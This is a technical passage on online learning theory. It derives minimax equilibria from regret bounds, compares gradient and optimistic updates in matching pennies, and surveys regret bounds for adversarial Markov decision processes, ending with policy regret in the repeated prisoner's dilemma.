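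## How two regret bounds give a minimax equilibrium

The regret bound for online gradient descent holds whatever produces the losses. It therefore also holds when they come from a second learner with the opposite goal, who may be running online gradient descent as well. If both learners have low regret, the averages of their choices are close to an equilibrium of the game between them. (In a CMDP, the two players will be the policy and the multiplier.)

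### Saddle points and the duality gap

One player chooses $x$ from a convex set $X$, the other chooses $y$ from a convex set $Y$, and the $x$-player pays the $y$-player $L(x,y)$. The game is convex-concave if $L$ is convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$ and concave in $y$ (meaning $-L$ is convex) for every fixed $x$. Each player then faces a convex loss whatever the other does. We also assume that both sets are closed and bounded, and that $L$ is continuous with bounded slopes.

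Matching pennies is a small example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The $x$-player pays 1 if the sides match and receives 1 if they differ. Both may randomize, so let $x$ be the first player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and define $y$ in the same way for the second player. The expected payment is then

$$L(x,y) = xy \quad \text{on } [-1,1]^2.$$

A saddle point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player can gain by moving alone:

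$$L(x^*, y) \le L(x^*, y^*) \le L(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ y \in Y.$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies the only one is $(0,0)$, where both players toss their coins fairly.

The duality gap measures how far a pair is from being a saddle point:

$$\text{gap}(x,y) = \max_{y' \in Y} L(x,y') - \min_{x' \in X} L(x',y).$$

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to the best reply to the other's current choice. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. In matching pennies it equals $|x| + |y|$.

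The simpler measure, the difference between $L(x,y)$ and its value at the saddle point, can be zero or negative at points that are not saddle points, as Orabona points out. At $(1,0)$, for example, the expected payment is 0, the same as at $(0,0)$, even though the $x$-player always shows heads and an opponent who noticed could win every round. The gap at $(1,0)$ is 1.

### From regret to the gap

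Suppose the players choose $x_t$ and $y_t$ simultaneously in each of $T$ rounds. Their regrets are

$$R_X = \sum_{t=1}^T L(x_t,y_t) - \min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^T L(x,y_t), \qquad R_Y = \max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^T L(x_t,y) - \sum_{t=1}^T L(x_t,y_t).$$

The payments actually made appear once with each sign, so they cancel in the sum:

$$R_X + R_Y = \max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^T L(x_t,y) - \min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^T L(x,y_t).$$

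Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the players' choices. Since $L$ is convex in $x$, playing $\bar x$ costs no more against any fixed $y$ than the $x_t$ cost on average. Since $L$ is concave in $y$, playing $\bar y$ earns at least as much against any fixed $x$ as the $y_t$ earned on average. Dividing by $T$ therefore gives

$$\text{gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \le \frac{R_X + R_Y}{T}.$$

In matching pennies, $D = 2$ and $G = 1$, so online gradient descent with the constant step $D/(G\sqrt T)$ gives each player regret at most $2\sqrt{T}$. The gap of the average strategies is then at most $4/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.04 after 10,000 rounds.

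Each player reacts to the other, but Arora and colleagues' objection to regret does not undermine the proof, because its conclusion concerns the fixed function $L$, not how the opponent would have responded to a different player.

### Von Neumann's theorem

The minimax theorem states that in a convex-concave game it makes no difference who has to commit first:

$$\min_{x}\max_{y} L(x,y) = \max_{y}\min_{x} L(x,y).$$

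On the left the $x$-player commits and the $y$-player replies, and on the right the order is reversed. That the left side is at least as large as the right is trivial, and it holds for any function. For any $x'$ and $y'$,

$$\max_{y} L(x',y) \ge L(x',y') \ge \min_{x} L(x,y'),$$

so replying is never worse than committing.

The other direction can fail if the payment is not convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. Let the payment be $(x-y)^2$ on $[-1,1]^2$, as in the guessing game. If the $x$-player commits first, the $y$-player picks the endpoint farther from $x$ and receives at least 1. If the $y$-player commits first, the $x$-player picks the same number and pays nothing. The two sides are 1 and 0, and the game has no saddle point, because the payment is convex in $y$ instead of concave.

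In the convex-concave case, let both players run online gradient descent. The smallest value of $\max_y L(x,y)$ is no larger than its value at $\bar x$, and the largest value of $\min_x L(x,y)$ is no smaller than its value at $\bar y$. Hence

$$\min_{x}\max_{y} L(x,y) - \max_{y}\min_{x} L(x,y) \le \text{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) \le \frac{R_X+R_Y}{T}.$$

The right side goes to zero as $T$ grows, and the left side doesn't depend on $T$, so the left side is at most zero. It is also at least zero by the trivial direction, so it equals zero. The $x$ that attains the minimum and the $y$ that attains the maximum therefore form a saddle point.

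Von Neumann published a topological proof of the theorem in 1928 for games in which each player has finitely many actions and may randomize. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) derives it from repeated play instead. After every round, the player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For $n$ actions with losses between 0 and 1, Hazan bounds this rule's regret by $\sqrt{2T\ln n}$.

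We could also prove the theorem with online gradient descent, but it is worse for solving large games of this type. The set of probability vectors has diameter $\sqrt2$, and the gradient can be as long as $\sqrt n$, so the algorithm's regret bound is $\sqrt{2nT}$. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 4,472, compared with 372 for multiplicative weights.

### When one player best-responds

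The $y$-player can also wait to see $x_t$ and then choose the $y_t$ that maximizes $L(x_t, y)$. No fixed $y$ could have earned more in any round, so $R_Y \le 0$ and

$$\text{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) \le \frac{R_X}{T}.$$

Hazan's proof of von Neumann's theorem uses this version. It works only because the $x$-player's regret bound holds even when the opponent chooses after seeing $x_t$. It also requires the $y$-player to solve a maximization problem exactly in each round, and gradients alone may not be enough to do that.

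In matching pennies, the $y$-player's best response is $y = 1$ when $x$ is positive and $y = -1$ when it is negative. An $x$-player who starts at 0.11 and moves in steps of 0.02 reaches 0.01 after five rounds, then alternates between 0.01 and $-0.01$, so the $y$-player alternates between 1 and $-1$. After 10,000 rounds the gap of the averages is about 0.0006, but the gap of every pair played from round six on is 1.01.

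The same argument applies to boosting, which combines many weak prediction rules into an accurate one. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, treat boosting as a game in which one player puts weights on $m$ training examples and the other replies with a rule whose weighted error is at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. Boosting assumes that such a rule exists for every choice of weights. If the weighting player has regret $R$ after $T$ rounds, at most a fraction $\tfrac12 - \gamma + R/T$ of the chosen rules misclassify any given example. Once $R/T$ falls below $\gamma$, their majority vote is correct on every training example.

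With multiplicative weights, this takes just over $2\ln m/\gamma^2$ rounds, or 1,382 rounds for $m = 1{,}000$ examples and $\gamma = 0.1$. The number of available rules doesn't affect this count, because the player choosing the rules contributes no regret.

### Stochastic gradient descent as the one-player case

If $L$ doesn't depend on $y$, the game reduces to minimizing a fixed convex function $F$. The gap becomes $F(\bar x) - \min F$, and the theorem turns a regret bound into a convergence rate.

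This is most useful when the exact gradient of $F$ is too expensive to compute. A learner training on a million examples, for instance, can compute the gradient on one randomly chosen example. Let $\tilde g_t$ be such an estimate, equal on average to $\nabla F(x_t)$ and never longer than $G$. Stochastic gradient descent is online gradient descent on the linear losses $f_t(x) = \tilde g_t^\top x$. For any $u$ in the set,

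$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar x)] - F(u) \le \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T \nabla F(x_t)^\top(x_t-u) = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T \tilde g_t^\top(x_t-u) \le \frac{DG}{\sqrt T}.$$

The first inequality uses convexity twice, to bound the value at the average by the average of the values and to bound each difference by a linear term. The equality holds because the noise has mean zero given $x_t$. The last step applies the regret bound for a constant step size. Hazan's decreasing steps give $3DG/(2\sqrt T)$ instead. With a constant step size, $D=2$, $G=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the expected value of $F(\bar x)$ is within 0.02 of the minimum. Halving that bound requires four times as many rounds.

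The proof needs a regret bound that holds against a reactive adversary, even though nobody is trying to mislead the learner. The vector $\tilde g_t$ estimates the slope at $x_t$, so the loss in round $t$ depends on the point the learner has just chosen, and a bound that covered only losses fixed in advance would not apply. The rate $1/\sqrt T$ is the best possible for this class of functions, so Orabona rejects the common belief that algorithms built for adversarial losses must be suboptimal for random ones.

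The bound above holds on average over the noise, so a single run may do worse. For losses between 0 and 1 computed on independent samples, Orabona proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess is at most the average regret plus $2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/T}$. At 95 percent confidence and 10,000 rounds, the added term is about 0.054, which is larger than the 0.02 from the regret bound.

### Gradient steps in matching pennies

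Now let both players of matching pennies take simultaneous gradient steps. Away from the edges of the square, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

The $x$-player moves towards tails when the opponent favours heads, and the $y$-player follows. By the time the $y$-player favours tails too, the $x$-player is turning back towards heads. The pair of choices therefore circles the saddle point. It also drifts outwards, since

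$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The averages behave differently. As long as no projection has taken place, summing the second update gives $y_{T+1} - y_1 = \eta\sum_t x_t$. Both $y_1$ and $y_{T+1}$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so $|\bar x| \le 2/(\eta T)$. The same bound holds for $\bar y$.

For the table, the players start at $(0.1, 0)$, where the gap is 0.1, and use the constant step $2/\sqrt T$. They don't reach the edges of the square in any of the three runs.

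| Rounds | Step size | Gap of the last pair | Gap of the averages | Guaranteed gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.045 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0045 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.00053 | 0.004 |

The averages have a gap about an eighth of the guaranteed bound. The last pair has a gap nearly ten times that of the starting point, and a longer run with smaller steps doesn't help.

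The pair doesn't converge with steps of $2/\sqrt t$ either. Each round without a projection multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by $1 + 4/t$, and the product of these factors grows without limit, so the pair must eventually get at least 1 away. It then stays at least 1 away, because a projection leaves at least one coordinate at 1 or $-1$, and a step without a projection increases the distance. The averages still converge to $(0,0)$, by the theorem.

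Orabona finds the same behaviour in the game $(x-5)(y-5)$ on a larger square. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, generalise this to $L = x^\top A y$ with an invertible matrix $A$ and no bounds on $x$ or $y$. Each singular value $\sigma$ of $A$ contributes a rotation whose radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$ per step.

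The proof of the gap bound doesn't rule any of this out, because it uses the individual pairs only through their sums. Convexity transfers the bound on the sums to the averages, but that step has no counterpart for a single pair. In matching pennies, replacing the last pair with any other changes each average by at most $2/T$, however bad the replacement is. Someone who wants a near-equilibrium therefore has to store the running averages or draw at random from all the pairs played.

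### Optimistic updates

A small change to the algorithm makes the last pair converge in this game. A player using optimistic gradient descent predicts that the next gradient will equal the current one, and steps against the prediction in advance. It also undoes the prediction it made a round earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta(2g_t - g_{t-1})\big), \qquad g_0 = 0.$$

The $y$-player uses the same rule on its own loss. In matching pennies this counteracts the delay that caused the outward drift, because each player now moves in response to where the other is heading. With a step size of 0.3, ordinary gradient steps increase the squared distance from the saddle point by 9 percent per round until the players reach the edge. After the first few rounds, optimistic steps reduce it by 10 percent per round. Starting from $(0.1,0)$, the optimistic players are within 0.0007 of the saddle point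 after 100 rounds.

Optimism also improves the averages. In the ordinary regret bound, the cost of overreacting grows with $\|g_t\|^2$. For an optimistic player it grows with $\|g_t - g_{t-1}\|^2$, the error of the prediction, and there is a negative term for the player's own movement. If $L$ is smooth, the $x$-player's gradient changes little when neither player moves much. In matching pennies it changes exactly as much as $y$ does. So when the two regret bounds are added, the negative term from one player's movement cancels the other player's prediction error:

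$$R_X + R_Y \le \frac{D^2}{\eta} + \eta\big(x_1^2+y_1^2\big) \quad \text{for } \eta \le \tfrac12.$$

With a step of 0.3, the right side is about 13.3 for any number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the gap of the averages is therefore at most 0.0013, compared with the earlier guarantee of 0.04. Orabona proves a rate of order $1/T$ for smooth convex-concave games in general. This is consistent with the $\sqrt T$ lower bound from coin flips, because that bound depends on abrupt changes of sign, which an opponent who takes small optimistic steps can't produce.

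Alternation, in which the $y$-player updates after seeing the $x$-player's new choice, is an alternative that takes less computation. Game-solving programs often use it. In matching pennies, away from the edges, it keeps $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ constant, so the pair moves around a fixed ellipse. This removes the outward drift and improves the averages, but the last pair still doesn't converge.

Even with optimism, convergence of the last pair needs its own proof. The argument for the averages also shows that with slightly smaller steps the players' movements shrink to zero, but Orabona warns that this doesn't guarantee convergence, since the increments of $\ln t$ also shrink to zero and the sequence never converges. He credits Popov (1980) with proving that two optimistic gradient players converge to a saddle point, a result that most researchers in the field overlooked until recently. For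 $L = x^\top A y$ with an invertible $A$ and no bounds on the choices, Liang and Stokes (2019) proved that the distance to the saddle point shrinks exponentially, as it does in matching pennies. Popov's theorem covers far more games but gives no rate, so a user can't calculate from it how many rounds to run before the last pair is good enough.

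## Decision processes whose losses are chosen by an adversary

Rosenberg and Mansour study adversarial MDPs, in which transitions are fixed but losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. A policy's expected loss isn't convex in its action probabilities, so the regret bound for online gradient descent doesn't cover gradient steps on those probabilities, and such steps can fail badly.

### Action probabilities

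The robot at the door needs only one more choice to run into this failure. The ramp still takes 5 minutes and the stairs 2, with a fall one time in ten, but a fallen robot can now call for help, which costs 10 minutes, or get up alone, which costs 50. Let $x$ be the probability that it takes the stairs and $y$ the probability that it gets up alone after a fall. Its expected time is

$$5(1-x) + x\big(2 + 0.1(10 + 40y)\big) = 5 - 2x + 4xy.$$

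The product $xy$ makes the average time non-convex. Taking the stairs and calling for help after a fall ($x=1$, $y=0$) takes 3 minutes on average. Taking the ramp while planning to get up alone ($x=0$, $y=1$) takes 5, because the robot never falls. At the midpoint, $x=y=\tfrac12$, a convex function would be at most 4, but the robot takes 5 minutes on average.

Suppose the losses are the same in every episode, and the learner starts at $x=0.1$, $y=0.9$ and takes gradient steps of size 0.01. At first the robot is so likely to get up alone that the stairs are slower than the ramp, so $x$ falls, reaching 0 after seven steps. The slope in $y$ is $4x$, so it is now 0 too, and $y$ stays at about 0.89. The robot takes the ramp in every later episode, which is 2 minutes slower than the best policy, so it loses about 20,000 minutes over 10,000 episodes.

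### Occupancy measures

We can avoid the product by describing a policy through the states it reaches. The occupancy measure $q(s,a)$ of a policy is the probability that an episode visits state $s$ and the policy takes action $a$ there. *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Zimin and Neu, 2013) assumes that each state belongs to only one step of the episode, so no episode visits a state twice. Any episode of fixed length satisfies this assumption if we include the step number in the state.

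The robot's episode has two steps. It starts at the door, and then it is either fallen or upright (where its only action is to walk on). The occupancy measure has five entries, and they satisfy three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
q(\text{door},\text{stairs}) + q(\text{door},\text{ramp}) &= 1,\\
q(\text{fallen},\text{help}) + q(\text{fallen},\text{alone}) &= 0.1\,q(\text{door},\text{stairs}),\\
q(\text{upright},\text{walk}) &= 0.9\,q(\text{door},\text{stairs}) + q(\text{door},\text{ramp}).
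\end{aligned}$$

Each equation sets the probability of acting in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. Conversely, any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, which we recover by dividing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches the state and any action will do.

Here is what happens when we average the two earlier policies in this new description.

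| | Stairs, then help | Ramp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q(\text{door},\text{stairs})$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $q(\text{door},\text{ramp})$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $q(\text{fallen},\text{help})$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $q(\text{fallen},\text{alone})$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q(\text{upright},\text{walk})$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected minutes | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The recovered policy takes the stairs half the time and, after a fall, calls for help with probability $0.05/0.05 = 1$. The ramp policy's plan to get up alone has no effect on the recovered policy, because the ramp policy never falls. The average loss is 4, the same as if the robot tossed a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies.

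The three equations in five unknowns leave two free variables, which we can take to be $u = q(\text{door},\text{stairs})$ and $v = q(\text{fallen},\text{alone})$. The allowed pairs form the triangle $0 \le v \le 0.1u \le 0.1$, and the expected time is $5 - 2u + 40v$. The square of action probabilities becomes a triangle because its edge $x=0$, where gradient descent got stuck, collapses to one corner. The expected time is linear in $u$ and $v$, so a learner can move straight from that corner towards the best policy.

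In general, the flow equations say that for every state $s$ after the first,

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,q(s',a'),$$

while the entries for the first state sum to 1. Together with $q \ge 0$ they define a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides. The expected loss in episode $t$ is $\langle q, \ell_t\rangle = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a)$, and the regret is the sum of $\langle q_t - q, \ell_t\rangle$ over the episodes for the best fixed $q$. This is the repeated game with linear losses. (A cost budget would add a linear inequality to the polytope, though respecting it in every episode is harder if the learner doesn't know the transitions or costs.)

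### Two ways to move on the polytope

Suppose an episode has $L$ steps, there are $N$ state-action pairs, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The entries of an occupancy measure are probabilities that sum to $L$, so its squared length is at most $L$. Since no entry is negative, two occupancy measures are at most $\sqrt{2L}$ apart. A loss vector has $N$ entries of at most 1, so its length is at most $\sqrt N$. With $D \le \sqrt{2L}$ and $G \le \sqrt N$, online gradient descent has

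$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{2LNT}.$$

For $L = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this bound is about $141\sqrt T$, or 14,142 after 10,000 episodes. No policy can lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound is trivial for the first 200 episodes.

The bound is loose because $G$ counts the loss of every pair in full, including pairs that the policy almost never visits. Online mirror descent lets us measure distance differently. The learner picks the $q$ that minimizes

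$$\eta\langle q, \ell_t\rangle + D_\psi(q, q_t),$$

where $D_\psi$ is a measure of distance built from a convex function $\psi$. If $D_\psi$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, this is online gradient descent. Zimin and Neu use the relative entropy, $\sum q \ln(q/q_t)$. Their algorithm multiplies each entry of $q_t$ by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(s,a)}$, as multiplicative weights does, and then finds the nearest point of the polytope in relative entropy. The second step reduces to an unconstrained convex problem with one variable per state, which a computer can solve efficiently.

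Johnson, Rumi and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs*, state a general bound for mirror descent that makes the two methods easy to compare. For gradient descent, the cost of overreacting in one episode is $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\sum \ell_t(s,a)^2$, which can reach $\eta N/2$. For the entropy version it is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a)^2 \le \frac{\eta L}{2},$$

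because each pair now counts only as much as the policy visits it. The cost of travelling is at most $L\ln(N/L)/\eta$ if the learner starts at the point of the polytope with the highest entropy. The best constant step then gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le L\sqrt{2T\ln(N/L)},$$

which is about $30\sqrt T$ in the worked case, or 3,035 after 10,000 episodes. It improves on the trivial bound from the tenth episode. Zimin and Neu's own proof has a slightly larger constant, $2L\sqrt{T\ln(N/L)}$, or about $43\sqrt T$.

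Zimin and Neu start from the policy that picks all actions equally often. That policy may hardly ever reach some states, so the relative entropy from it to another policy can exceed $L\ln(N/L)$. One example is an episode of ten steps with two actions each, where one action leads on and the other leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The relative entropy from the uniform policy to the policy that always goes on is 38.1, while $L\ln(N/L)$ is 13.4. Starting from the point of highest entropy avoids this problem.

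Zimin and Neu also give a lower bound of $0.03L\sqrt{T\ln N}$ on the regret of every algorithm. This is only about $0.8\sqrt T$ here, but it depends on $L$ and $T$ in the same way as the upper bound, and on $N$ in nearly the same way, so any further improvement for the worst losses would be mostly in the constant.

The ranking can reverse if few pairs carry any loss. Johnson and colleagues give the example of car navigation, where there are far fewer traffic jams than roads. If at most $M$ pairs have a non-zero loss in any episode, then $G \le \sqrt M$, and the bound for gradient descent falls to $\sqrt{2LMT}$. In the worked case this is below $30\sqrt T$ whenever $M$ is 46 or less. The entropy method doesn't benefit in the same way. Johnson and colleagues construct three-step problems with two actions and at most three pairs with non-zero loss, in which the entropy method's regret still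 grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of states. This happens because the method's highest-entropy start favours actions that lead to many different states, whether or not those states carry any loss. To fix this, they use a family of functions $\psi$ between the entropy and the squared Euclidean norm, for which $\ln M$ replaces $\ln N$ in the bound (apart from a term for the length of the episode).

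### One learner per state

The other approach keeps the action probabilities but uses a separate regret minimizer for each state. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) introduced this approach, which relies on an identity for the difference between two policies.

Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's policy in episode $t$ and $\pi^*$ the comparator. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability that the comparator visits $s$, and $Q_t(s,a)$ for the expected remaining loss if the learner takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi_t$ afterwards. Now imagine a policy that follows $\pi^*$ for the first $h$ steps and $\pi_t$ for the rest. At $h=0$ it is the learner's policy, and at $h=L$ it is the comparator. Raising $h$ by one changes the action at a single step, which the policy reaches with the comparator's probabilities. Adding up these changes gives

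$$V^{\pi_t}(\ell_t) - V^{\pi^*}(\ell_t) = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \big(\pi_t(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

The inner sum is the learner's excess loss in an ordinary online game played at state $s$, with $Q_t(s,\cdot)$ as the loss vector. The weights $\mu(s)$ are the same in every episode because the comparator and the transitions are fixed, so low regret at every state implies low regret overall.

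The identity also explains why the robot got stuck. The ordinary gradient for an action in state $s$ is $Q_t(s,a)$ times the *learner's* probability of reaching $s$. Once the robot stops using the stairs, that probability is zero for the fallen state. The per-state method leaves it out. From the same starting point, with the same step size of 0.01, it cuts $y$ from 0.9 to 0 in three steps, since getting up alone is 40 minutes slower than calling for help. The stairs then become attractive, and the robot plays the best policy from episode 49.

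With multiplicative weights at every state, regret at a state with $k$ steps left is at most $k\sqrt{2T\ln A}$ for $A$ actions. The comparator visits one state per step, so the total is at most

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\sqrt{2T\ln A}.$$

If the 1,000 pairs are 100 states with 10 actions each, this bound is $118\sqrt T$, about four times the entropy bound, but the learner never has to project onto the polytope. It computes the $Q_t$ by working backwards from the last step and updates each state separately. Even-Dar and co-authors actually analysed a process that never restarts, where the regret is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln A}$. The mixing time $\tau$ measures how long the starting state continues to affect the process.

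### Seeing less of the losses and transitions

Both methods require the learner to know the transition probabilities and to see the whole loss function after each episode. A real robot sees only the losses on its own path, which is called bandit feedback. For this case, Zimin and Neu replace the loss of a visited pair with $\ell_t(s,a)/q_t(s,a)$, and that of an unvisited pair with zero. For a pair that the policy visits with probability 0.05 and whose loss is 0.8, the estimate is 16 on a visit and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. This estimate is again noisy. The expected overreaction term for each pair is now of order $\eta\ell_t(s,a)^2$, without the small factor $q_t(s,a)$, so the sum over all pairs can reach $N$ instead of $L$. The bound rises by a factor of $\sqrt{N/L}$, which is 10 in the worked case.

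If the transitions are unknown as well, the learner knows neither the polytope nor the probability to divide by. The algorithm in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) counts the observed transitions and keeps a set of transition functions compatible with the counts. It runs mirror descent over all occupancy measures that some function in this set allows. To estimate a loss, it divides by the largest visiting probability that any function in the set allows. The estimates therefore tend to be too low, especially for pairs the learner knows little about, which encourages it to try them.

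The table compares the four settings for $L=10$ and $S=100$ states with 10 actions each. The two bounds for unknown transitions leave out constants and logarithms, so their entries in the last column give only a rough scale.

| Transitions | Losses revealed | Regret bound | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | All | $2L\sqrt{T\ln(N/L)}$ | $43\sqrt T$ |
| Known | On the path | $2\sqrt{LNT\ln(N/L)}$ | $429\sqrt T$ |
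| Unknown | All | $LS\sqrt{AT}$ | $3{,}162\sqrt T$ |
| Unknown | On the path | $LS\sqrt{AT}$ | $3{,}162\sqrt T$ |

Rosenberg and Mansour proved the bound for unknown transitions with all losses revealed. Jin and colleagues matched it for bandit feedback, where the best earlier rate without extra assumptions was $T^{3/4}$. When the transitions are unknown, hiding most of the losses therefore doesn't worsen the known rate, because learning the transitions already adds that much regret. At this rough scale, the bound is trivial for the first 100,000 episodes.

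Some of that extra regret may be avoidable, because the best known lower bound is of order $L\sqrt{SAT}$, a factor of $\sqrt S$ below the upper bound. Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, still describe closing this gap as an open problem.

Not knowing the range of the losses also increases the regret bound more here than in the basic game. Chen and Zhang (2024) give trading as an example in *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, since price swings have no natural limit. Their algorithm clips each loss at a threshold and, when a loss exceeds it, raises the threshold to twice the size of that loss. With unknown transitions and bandit feedback, the regret bound is $\sqrt S$ times larger than when the range is known, which is another factor of 10 with 100 states.

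Most of these bounds limit only the expected regret, so the regret in a single run can be much larger. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2020) cite Exp3 as an example in *Bias no more*. Exp3 is a classic bandit algorithm whose expected regret is close to optimal, but its regret in a given run is linear in $T$ with constant probability. The expected regret can stay small only because other runs have regret far below zero. Lee and colleagues raise the step size for actions whose probability has become very small, so that the algorithm responds quickly if such an action improves. For adversarial MDPs with unknown transitions, they prove a high-probability bound that grows with the square root of the best policy's total loss instead of $\sqrt T$, so the learner's regret is small when some policy avoids nearly all loss.

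### Transitions chosen by an adversary

All these results require fixed transitions. If an adversary can change the transitions, the polytope and the weights $\mu(s)$ in the per-state identity differ from episode to episode. The best policy in hindsight also becomes much harder to find, because no single MDP summarizes the past episodes. When transitions are fixed, it is the best policy for the sum of the loss functions, which one backward pass computes.

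Sublinear regret can be computationally hard to achieve when the adversary controls the transitions as well as the losses. Suppose each state stands for a true-or-false variable, and the two actions in a state set its value. In every episode the adversary picks a clause such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" and sends the learner through the states for the variables in that clause. The learner incurs a loss of 1 if none of its choices makes the clause true. A fixed deterministic policy is then an assignment of truth values. If some assignment satisfies every clause, a learner with sublinear regret would find one that satisfies nearly all of them. Doing so is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm to exist.

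*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) credits Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2013) with proving that sublinear regret is computationally hard in this setting, even if the learner sees all the transitions and losses after each episode. In the worked case, multiplicative weights over all $10^{100}$ deterministic policies would have regret of at most $215\sqrt T$, but keeping a weight for each policy is infeasible. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' paper, *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), also gives regret bounds for processes in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly.

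If the learner sees only its own path, information runs short too. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that regret against the best fixed policy is then at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^L\,T},\ T\big\}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2^L}$ grows from 32 with 10 steps to 32,768 with 30 steps, and the lower bound stays linear in $T$ for about a billion episodes at that length.

The proof combines a fixed hidden string with a second string that the adversary redraws at random in each episode. The learner's problem resembles opening a lock with a 20-digit binary code. If a light stays green as long as the digits entered so far are correct, each failed attempt reveals one more digit, so the learner fails at most 20 times. But if the adversary randomly swaps the meanings of red and green after each digit in every episode, the light gives no information, and a failed attempt rules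 out only one of 1,048,576 codes. The learner then needs about half a million attempts on average, whereas the best fixed policy enters the right code every time.

Useful guarantees are possible when transitions are neither fixed nor fully adversarial. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) prove regret of order $\sqrt T + C$, up to logarithms and other parameters, where $C$ measures how adversarial the transitions are. The bound keeps its $\sqrt T$ rate as long as $C$ grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* studies an adversary that controls only some steps of each episode. The exponential factor then depends on the number of those steps. With 10 actions, it is $10^2$ for two adversarial steps and $10^{10}$ for ten. The algorithm is still computationally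 inefficient.

Transitions often change because other agents act in the same environment. In a Markov game, the next state depends on the actions of several players, so the learner's transitions change when an opponent changes policy. According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), a learner who sees only the opponent's actions can't compete efficiently with the best fixed policy, even if the opponent switches among just a few policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible, provided the opponent has few policies to choose from or the comparison class is small enough, but the computation can still be intractable.

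Researchers therefore use a weaker benchmark, the minimax value of the game, which is the loss that the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. A learner can approach this value without learning to exploit a particular opponent. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) reports the $\sqrt T$ rate for games in which the learner doesn't see the opponent's actions. An earlier algorithm with a fixed step size has regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$ in some two-step games, even if the opponent changes its policy only once.

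### Opponents that react

An adversary who leaves the transitions alone can still react to the learner through the losses. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Ordinary regret changes only the last choice and leaves the history as it was:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x).$$

The policy regret of Arora and colleagues replaces the whole history:

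$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x,\dots,x).$$

If the losses don't depend on past choices, the two are equal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose each player loses 0.4 if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0.2 and the cooperator loses 1. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The results after 1,000 rounds are as follows.

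| Learner | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 799.4 | 0 | 399.4 |
| Always cooperates | 400 | 200 | 0 |

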